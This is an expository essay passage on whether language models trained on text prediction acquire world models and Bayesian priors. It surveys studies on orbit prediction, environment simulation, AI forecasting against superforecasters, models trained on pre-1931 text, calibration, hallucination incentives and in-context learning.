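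Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the first study encoded positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see.

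With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results were the other way round, and they could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. A little algebra shows why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

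If a planet moves along a line from 10 to 12 in one time step, it would reach 14 in the next with no force on it. If the sun's pull holds it back by 0.3, it reaches 13.7. A network given only 10 and 12 has to calculate the 0.3 from the planet's distance to the sun, which amounts to calculating the force. A network given the last hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them instead.

The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, because noise in any one position affected it less. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The network had still learned something true about orbits, since these planets do follow ellipses, but its predictions would fail if, for instance, a second star passed through the system. Liu and colleagues looked for forces inside the network and did not test how it would generalise to a new task, so their study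 explains the failure that Vafa and colleagues found but does not fully reverse it.

The networks in both studies had no post-training, but they had also never been trained on physics texts. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three post-trained language models that had been trained on such texts: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given the positions in a solar system at 450 times, along with the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the others. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test used only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is little evidence about current systems, but it shows that a model can be trained on many statements of Newton's law and still fail to recognise a case of it.

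### Predicting what an action will do

Sutton cares most about predicting what follows from an action, which is what a world model does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that next-token prediction might teach a system some of this, even though nobody designed it to, because people often write about what they did and what happened next.

Li, Wang and colleagues (December 2025) tested how well language models can simulate five text-based environments. The model receives the history so far and an agent's next action, such as opening a drawer, and must predict the environment's reply. A prediction is correct only if it matches the real reply exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model that outperformed the other prompted models in most of these tests, and for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B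 after training on records of actions and outcomes.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, after training on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| School science experiments (SciWorld) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
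| Replies from software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The low scores without examples are partly due to wording. A model may correctly predict that the drawer will open but not produce the exact sentence that the program prints. Three examples show how the program words its output, which could account for much of the improvement, although the study does not separate gains in matching the wording from gains in predicting what happens. GPT-5, also post-trained, improved from 35.1% to 67.1% on the household tasks.

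Qwen2.5-7B began as a base model, but it was scored after the extra training, so nothing in the table measures ordinary text prediction alone. In the extra training, developers trained the network to predict the next piece of a document, much as in pretraining, but the documents were now tens of thousands of records of an agent acting and an environment responding. The agent was GPT-4o, so the network never acted and learned from another system's experience. Sutton might welcome the result as evidence for the value of experience, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that predicting tokens cannot teach a system how the world will respond.

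Accuracy on single steps doesn't rule out errors that add up over a whole task, so Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulated environments and then repeated the same actions in the real ones. In the household tasks, agents working directly in the real environment succeeded 61.5% of the time on average, while actions chosen inside the Qwen simulation succeeded 59.2% of the time when repeated in the real environment. In the shopping environment, where search results vary enormously, the figures were 30.2% and 20.1%.

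*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for machine-learning experiments. The researchers trained a small language model on nearly 500,000 records of programs and their output. The model then predicted the output of 1,700 new programs without running them, including any error messages and the final score. Its predictions agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that received only instructions.

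Some of that success came from familiarity with the tasks, which were the same in training and testing. Copying the final score of the most similar program in the training records came within 5% of the true score in 55.6% of cases. The trained model came that close in 78.1% of cases, so it did more than look up an old answer. The best prompted model did so in only 18.6%, so general training on text was a poor substitute for records from that particular setting.

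### Forecasting the news

Unlike a simulated drawer, elections, prices and wars don't follow rules that somebody wrote, and forecasters can test their predictions of them only by waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark in which forecasters give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the others from databases of prices, conflicts and economic statistics. AI systems are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

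Early language models were clearly less accurate forecasters than superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. The superforecasters were still first overall at the start of that month, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company in the AI forecasting business.

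Calling two forecasters "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them equal. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give no good reason to think either the system or the humans are better. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the p-values were around 0.15, which is more consistent with a real human lead.

The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are competing against people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that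 with so many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Individual people still took the top four places. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

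#### What the forecasts owe to text

None of these systems is a base model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI forecasters as chat models inside software that adds research and other steps. It calls the chat models on their own "base models", although they have had post-training. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. ForecastBench also allows entrants to train their models further.

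On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which a system could simply repeat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the entries with a hypothetical one that does this. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not do reliably better either.

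This matters for Sutton's claim because a market price summarises what people think. A system that copies the price can look like a good forecaster by predicting what a person would say. Good results on the questions drawn from databases are harder to explain this way. Seventeen AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on those questions in July's preliminary ranking, though such questions favour anyone who can look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things have happened.

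#### Keeping the answers out

The surest way to keep a model from having read the answer is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. This is slow, so many researchers test models on old questions and try to hide the outcome. A model's stated training cutoff gives only partial protection, because later text can enter through post-training. Web search adds to the risk, because a page published before the event may have been updated since, and search engines often return it under its old date.

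*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on questions from two finished rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its makers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks fell at random and the system read 20 results for each question, about 28% of questions would have at least one leak. The system's forecasts of 64 unresolved markets did not have this problem, but they were too few to show whether it was better than the market.

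### Results that nobody had published

The results of scientific experiments are another kind of unseen outcome. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Typically, some participants read a message and others did not, and the result was the difference between their answers. The predicted differences correlated with the actual ones at 0.85. For experiments unpublished when developers trained GPT-4, the correlation was 0.90, so the model was not just remembering the results.

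GPT-4 had post-training, and in any case Sutton could accept this study without changing his mind, because survey experiments measure what people say.

Neuroscience is a better test, because the outcomes are measurements of brains and behaviour. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested whether models and human experts could tell the original abstract of a recent paper from a copy with a changed result, such as a brain region becoming more active instead of less active. The researchers counted the version whose words a model rated more probable as its choice, so the models needed no instructions. The models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average and the human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

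In the study, base models did better than versions of the same models trained for chat. This is the most direct evidence against Sutton's claim, because models trained only to predict text favoured what had happened over a plausible alternative. However, the rest of each abstract, which describes the background and the experiment, was written by a scientist who knew the result, so the wording may contain hints that a real forecaster would not have.

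### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish writing from before 1918, lists several related projects. One, ChronoGPT, has a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that economists can test forecasts of a given year using a model that hasn't read about that year.

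Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained the largest of these models, talkie, on English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times* were to the model. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, surprise rises sharply after 1930, peaks for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The researchers also tuned a second version for conversation. Its output described another world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", a view many people held in 1930.

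In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did something similar with TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. For each of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, they divided the model's loss on a description of the event by the description's length. A 50-byte description with a total loss of 52 nats, for example, scores 52/(50 × ln 2), or 1.5 bits per byte. TypewriterLM's scores were higher for events after 1913, meaning that it predicted those descriptions less well, while the scores of a modern base model, Llama-3.1-8B, were fairly level throughout.

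A sentence about a television broadcast would surprise a model trained on text up to 1913 because of its vocabulary, whether or not the broadcast took place, so the rise in surprise is a poor measure of how badly the model predicts the future. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) scored classical Chinese models on histories that later writers had compiled year by year. For a model whose text ends in 1840, surprise started to rise before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that made up much of its recent material stop in 1820. Surprise also rose for models of older text with no such cutoff. The score mostly reflects how much training text a model had about a given year. To find out whether the 1913 model could forecast, researchers would need to compare its surprise at real events with its surprise at equally plausible invented ones, as the neuroscience study did with abstracts.

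Surprise is more useful for detecting leaks of later text into the training data. Such leaks are hard to avoid. Scans of old books include library stamps, modern catalogue entries and lines such as "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly names the American president of 1936, six years after its training text is supposed to end. Chat training is another possible source of leaks, because its examples usually come from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues restricted the replies in their examples to words found in passages written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

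#### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder use for such models. In the talkie report's version of his question, quoted by Willison (2026), he asks whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

The test suits this debate because passing it would take more than predicting familiar patterns. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. A system like the one that fitted ellipses could add a correction for Mercury and predict its position very well. General relativity explains the shift and also predicts how far starlight bends near the sun, which astronomers did not measure until the eclipse of 1919. A model that produced the theory could therefore be checked against observations that nobody had made when its training text was written.

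Current models trained on old text are too weak for a failure to mean much. TypewriterLM answered 43% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern base model, answered 77%. There is much less old text to learn from. A success would also be hard to interpret, because one stray footnote from 1920 could have supplied the idea.

### Calibration and guessing

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, not only about the next token. A calibrated model may often be wrong, but its confidence matches how often it is right. The researchers asked a model the same question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.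 Across a range of question sets, when about 70% of a base model's answers agreed, the common answer was right about 70% of the time.

Nobody trained the models for this, and the paper explains it as a by-product of the log loss, which is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer to one recognisable type of question but is right only half the time. Lowering that probability to 50% would reduce its loss. If the model can identify such questions early on, the adjustment is easy to learn, and pretraining should already have made it.

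The explanation implies that calibration will fail when a model can't predict the distribution of its own answers in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it does fail when a model reasons at length before answering, since the model can't predict what the reasoning will conclude. Reinforcement learning in post-training also damaged calibration. It rewards good answers, so a model earns no extra reward for giving a second-best answer 30% of the time just because that answer is 30% likely to be right.

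Calibration on these tests is measured against an answer key. If the key and the training text share a mistake, a model can be perfectly calibrated against the key and still be wrong about the world. Calibration also requires little information. A model that gave each day of the year a probability of 1/365 as a stranger's birthday would be calibrated, even though nearly every date it named would be wrong.

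*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models state falsehoods confidently, using birthdays as its main example. Many facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't read. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays people might ask about will not have appeared at all (statisticians use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed). A base model that names a date in those cases will almost always be wrong, even if its training text contained no errors.

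Kalai and colleagues blame post-training and its tests for models' continued guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance. The researchers suggest announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so someone who is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should decline.

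Current models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the factual questions it failed to get right, and declined or held back on the rest. Its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported figures of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All of these models have had post-training, so the differences probably have more to do with what their developers rewarded than with what the models learned from predicting text. The figures also don't measure calibration directly, because a model may have a good internal estimate of its chances and still guess if its training rewarded guessing.

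### How far the accuracy reaches

Sutton's claim is false as a general statement about text prediction. The neuroscience results were real-world outcomes, and base models distinguished them from invented alternatives more reliably than experts did. The forecasting results show that systems built on such models can come close to the best human forecasters, though an unknown part of their success comes from post-training and search.

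His claim is closer to true where there are few records. Models were poor at predicting what a particular program or software tool would return until they were trained on records of that setting. The orbit experiments show a more serious weakness, because the network had plenty of records and predicted orbits almost perfectly without using the forces that produce them. It isn't clear that more records of the same kind would have helped, since a network that already predicts the next position gains little in training from learning anything else. Accuracy on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on questions that depend on the same facts in a new way.

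## Do a language model's expectations respond to evidence as priors should?

A prior should be accurate and should also change when relevant evidence arrives. Richard Sutton doubts that a language model's expectations do this once training ends. He told Patel that the model "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened".

### Surprise and fixed weights

Software can easily measure a model's surprise at a user's message by computing the model's loss on each token, as in pretraining. The loss is high when a message suddenly turns from hotels to volcanoes. But the software normally doesn't use this loss, and the model's weights stay the same.

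The model's later predictions do change. If a user mentions that her sister is vegetarian, the model will suggest different restaurants ten messages later. But this is not the kind of learning Sutton means. When Patel described a new employee who gradually picks up context about clients and the company, Sutton replied that in a system that learns continually, such information "just goes into the weights". He argued that nobody could supply it in advance, because the employee has to learn about particular people and "what they like, as opposed to what average people like".

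A language model loses what it learned in context when the software clears the conversation, but this doesn't show that the model had no prior. Suppose Ana estimates the probability that a coin will land heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. Her forecast changes as she tosses the coin, but her formula stays the same. An ideal Bayesian always works like this, because her prior and likelihoods already fix what she will expect after any run of evidence. A network with fixed weights is also a fixed rule that turns evidence into predictions. If Ana forgot the tosses every night, she couldn't build on them the next day, but she would still have a prior each morning.

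A better argument for changing the weights is that a model's fixed rule may have no good response to some situations, and a longer conversation may not supply one. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, call their version of this argument the big world hypothesis. They told Sequoia Capital that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

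Javed accepted that context changes a model's state and that the model uses the new state to make its next prediction. He also gave an example of a model whose weights change after release. As he understood it, the code editor Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the model in one batch. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everybody else's data. Updating the whole model after every example instead damages what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

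Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the problem is "totally curable". His remedy gives each weight its own step size, which the system also learns, so that a new example barely moves most weights. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, as does continual backprop, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Javed said developers could not simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because a model would have to learn with them from the beginning. Sutton hoped to combine the pieces over the next couple of years. In 2026, some developers were already updating weights from use, but Sutton's continuous learning from one stream of experience was still a plan.

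### How pretraining can install a prior

How a model responds to new context depends on its pretraining. Suppose a program writes 1,000 documents, each a list of coin tosses. Half the documents record tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and half record tosses of one that lands heads 20% of the time. No document identifies its coin. A network learns from these documents to predict the next toss.

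About 500 of the documents begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss is also heads in 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, which makes 340 out of 500, or 68%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the documents, so training pushes the network towards giving heads a probability of 68% after a first heads.

Bayes' theorem gives the same figure. With a prior of one half for each coin, a single head raises the probability of the first coin to 80%, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, both methods give about 76%. Nobody programmed the theorem into the network or told it that there were two coins. In general, the prediction with the lowest loss is

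P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | source) × P(source | text so far),

where the sum runs over all the sources that could have produced the text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that language models learn from context in this way, by working out which hidden "concept" lies behind a prompt.

The prior in this example is the mix of documents. If 90% of them had come from the first coin, the network would have learned to give the first toss a 74% chance of heads. A model trained on human writing similarly gets its prior from how often people write about things.

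*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) draws on de Finetti, who replaced beliefs about a coin's hidden bias with beliefs about future tosses. In the paper's example, a model is given some of a patient's answers to a psychiatric questionnaire. To measure the model's uncertainty about the patient's condition, a researcher has it generate the remaining answers many times. The more the completed questionnaires differ in the condition they point to, the less certain the model is.

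This method requires the model to treat the answers as exchangeable, but transformers normally keep track of position and are not guaranteed to ignore it. In tests on deliberately simple data, Ye and Namkoong got the best results by changing which earlier items the network could use for each prediction. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) likewise concludes that transformers can learn to predict as Bayesians do, but that this depends on their training.

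### A prior built on purpose

Some researchers choose the mix of training sources themselves to give a network a particular prior, and they call the result a prior-fitted network. One of these, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables of data. It learns to fill in missing values in a huge number of artificial datasets, which a program generates from randomly chosen rules. It can then fill in missing values in a real table without any change to its weights.

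In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) applied the recipe to text. For each training sequence, they generated a new artificial "language", a small random program in which a few dozen variables influence one another and produce one byte at each step. The network trained on 150 billion bytes of this output and no human writing. Because no language repeated, the network could reduce its loss only by inferring each one from the preceding bytes.

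They then gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. At the start of a text its loss was 8 bits per byte, equivalent to guessing at random among the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. A loss of 2.4 bits means giving the correct byte a probability of 19%, and a loss of 0.9 bits means 54%.

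The network could also learn some sequences that follow a mathematical rule. When predicting which whole numbers are prime, its loss fell to 0.28 bits per number, while a forecaster who knew only how common primes are at that point in the sequence would have scored 0.37. On the binary digits of π, its loss stayed at 1 bit per digit, no better than giving 0 and 1 equal odds.

Human language influenced this prior indirectly. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich designed a family of programs whose output shares some statistical features with real text, and they chose the training settings by how well the network then predicted natural language. Their result still shows how much a system can learn from evidence while its weights stay fixed. It also shows the limit that bothers Sutton, since the network starts Hindi again at 8 bits per byte if someone clears the context after a million bytes of it.

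### When a model reads its own predictions

The arguments about coins and artificial languages describe what pretraining rewards, but a real model may fall short of that. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property, which every Bayesian forecaster of exchangeable data must satisfy. It requires that adding data drawn from the forecaster's own predictions leave its forecast unchanged on average.

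Ana can illustrate it without tossing her coin again. After seven heads in ten tosses, she gives the next toss an 8/12 chance of heads. If it did land heads, her forecast for the toss after that would rise to 9/13, and if it landed tails, the forecast would fall to 8/13. Weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, the average is

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 2/3,

which is her present forecast. Now suppose a language model also starts at 2/3, but goes to 80% after writing "heads" itself and to 60% after writing "tails". Its average forecast is then about 73%. It has become more confident of heads although nobody has tossed anything.

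Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". In their example, a company halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients might ask a model to simulate the other 50 and stop the trial if the results look poor. If the model's forecasts drift as it simulates patients, the decision will depend partly on the drift.

Falck and colleagues showed language models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. When the models added 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often did not. When they added 100, more fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

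They acknowledge that rare errors can cause drift over a long run. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps, so they concentrated on fairly short runs. Passing the test would not prove much either, because a forecaster who says 67% however the coin lands would pass perfectly while learning nothing.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but proposes measuring how much they worsen predictions. If the correct forecast is 2/3 and a model gives 70%, its average loss is only about 0.004 bits per toss higher than the correct forecast's loss of about 0.92 bits, a difference too small to notice for most purposes. The effect could be much larger when a model reads its own output, as in the simulated trial, because each error becomes part of the evidence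 for the next prediction.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions many times each, with its earlier answers in view. The model's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Further training it to match its own later predictions from the start removed much of the drift.

A forecast can become stable without becoming better. On a test of common-sense questions, the answers the model settled on were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the researchers asked it once. Accuracy returned to 78% when they first showed the model five answers it had given separately. Kim and colleagues also found that reducing drift did not always improve calibration, and warn that their method stabilises a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones.

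This is expected when the training signal comes from the model itself. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had earlier found that small language models became more coherent by training on text they had generated. Such training can remove contradictions, but it adds no information about the world.

### Learning from real evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* tested how the accuracy and stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o change when a passage of information accompanies a question. On science questions, a relevant and correct passage raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 85% to 94% and its accuracy from 67% to 84%.

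A passage about another question should have made no difference, but GPT-3.5's confidence fell to 71% and its accuracy to 53%. GPT-4o's confidence fell less, from about 93% to 86%. So many additional wrong answers are hard to excuse, although an irrelevant passage might confuse people too, since they would assume somebody had included it for a reason.

The results for false passages are harder to interpret. On mathematics problems, false working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The study treats a rise like this as a failure, because evidence against an answer should lower confidence in it. But the models rated their confidence in whichever answer they gave, and that answer could change. A student who mistakenly trusted a false worked solution would also switch to the wrong answer and feel surer of it, which would be a reasonable way to revise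 a belief given that trust.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a task in which the right response can be calculated exactly. The task is close to Sutton's example of learning what one particular person likes. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three new flights to the same simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A traveller who picks a direct flight for $750 over a slow one for $100 cannot care only about saving money.

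A program called the Bayesian Assistant started by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely and applied Bayes' theorem after each choice. The table shows how often each participant recommended the right flight on new sets of options, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Who recommends | After one round (%) | After five rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |
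| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on travellers' true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57 | 76 |

Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, learned nothing from four more rounds. Asking models to reason step by step or having them play 30 rounds did not help much. Base models did no better, so post-training did not cause the problem. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest flight. This is the failing Sutton described, since the model relies on what average people like.

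Training largely fixed it, and the last two rows of the table bear on what a model can learn from ground truth. The Bayesian Assistant was often wrong, especially in early rounds, yet its guesses made better training examples than the travellers' true choices. One likely reason is that the true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet. Two travellers with the same history may choose different flights, so the correct answers give the network conflicting examples, while the Assistant's guess is always the one the evidence supports. With enough examples, the network should learn much the same thing from the true choices, but it learns faster from good guesses. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task for which Qiu and colleagues could not easily have written a Bayesian program.

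A model could copy the Assistant's recommendations without inferring anything about the traveller. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, therefore looked inside the three versions of Gemma. The version trained on the Assistant's guesses matched the Assistant's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version. When the version trained on guesses did not match the Assistant's choice, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%.

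The researchers used probes to read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of both trained networks, and could read them more accurately in the version trained on guesses. They found no such estimates in the original model. When they inserted different preferences into the version trained on guesses, its recommendations changed to some extent, so the estimates at least partly caused them. They also copied estimates from this version into the one trained on true choices. This raised the second version's agreement with the Assistant, but not to 84%, which suggests that it was also worse at using the estimates.

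*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes a related method that makes the estimates visible. The model learns to write down a Bayesian teacher's beliefs as well as the teacher's actions. In a word-guessing game, for example, it writes a verdict on every remaining candidate before its next move.

All these tests used models much smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the low scores of untrained models may be out of date. The improvement after training is more informative because it shows that even a small transformer can learn to revise its expectations in roughly the right way.

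### Priors for statisticians

Statisticians can also ask a model for a prior and revise it themselves. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues tried this in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression* (2025). They used ChatGPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus on two real datasets, one on heart disease in 303 patients and one on the strength of concrete. For each variable, such as a patient's age or the amount of water in the concrete, the models produced a bell-shaped prior for its effect on the outcome, with an explanation of the choice.

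Claude reasoned that men have about twice the risk of heart disease that women have. The statistical model measures effects as logarithms of odds ratios, and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7, so Claude proposed a prior for the effect of sex centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. ChatGPT cited odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5 from the medical literature and arrived at the same prior.

All three models got the direction of every effect right in both datasets, but they were much worse at setting the right level of certainty. Riegler and colleagues had asked for more than one set of priors, and each model supplied a "moderately informative" set and a vaguer, "weakly informative" one. All three assigned more confidence to the moderate set (60% for ChatGPT and 65% for the others). Yet many of the moderate priors were so narrow that they gave little probability to the values the data supported,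 and they often matched the data less well than the vague ones. In the vague set, ChatGPT and Gemini erred in the opposite direction by centring every heart disease prior on zero, which discarded the directions they had got right.

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 carries roughly as much information as 178 patients. In a simple comparison of n patients, split evenly between men and women and between sick and healthy, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about √(16/n), which equals 0.3 when n is about 178. If the prior is centred in the right place, a researcher could reach the same precision with that many fewer patients. But if the data from the 303 real patients gave an estimated effect of 1.3, the prior would lower the estimate to about 1.08.

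Disagreement with one dataset does not prove that a prior is wrong. The priors from all three models gave age a far larger effect on the risk of heart disease than it had among these patients. Riegler and colleagues found the weak effect in the data surprising, since doctors have long known that the risk rises with age. The patients may have been unusual. The published figures may also have come from analyses that adjusted for different things, in which case the priors were right about age in general but wrong for this particular equation. The researchers treat the data only as a practical benchmark.

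*Large Language Bayes* gives the language model even more of the work. The user describes a problem in ordinary words, and the language model writes many statistical models of it. Other software then fits each one to the data and takes a weighted average of the results. This software approximates the revision that Bayes' theorem requires, even if the language model would revise its own expectations badly.

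### Role, coherence and usefulness

A model can supply a useful prior without holding it. A reference book that lists odds ratios could have supplied the same 0.7, and nobody would say the book had expectations about heart disease. When a statistician adopts the number, it becomes the statistician's prior. The experiment with heart patients does show that a model's output can be about something other than words, because the condition of 303 people's hearts could be evidence against it.

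Coherence, at the other extreme, is too strict a requirement. No model in these tests revised its expectations exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, but neither did the people who recommended flights, and they surely had some expectations about what travellers like.

It makes more sense to ask whether an expectation plays the role of a prior, that is, whether it comes before some evidence and then moves in the direction the evidence supports. By that standard, the same model can have priors about one subject and not another. The network that learned to predict Hindi from context had a prior about how sequences of symbols behave. Gemma acquired something close to a prior about travellers after learning from the Bayesian Assistant. Before that, five rounds of evidence had no effect on its recommendations. Sutton's complaint was fair in that case, although Gemma's developers responded with more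 training on examples, not the continual learning he recommends.

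## What does a reward signal add?

Sutton's remedy for a system that only copies examples is a reward, which he thinks settles what the system should do. But a reward is a number, and its connection to the truth depends on how developers compute it. For language models, they mainly use human preferences, automatic checks of answers, or measurements of what happened after a model acted.

### How developers compute rewards

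#### Human preferences

Developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every reply a score r that fits these choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

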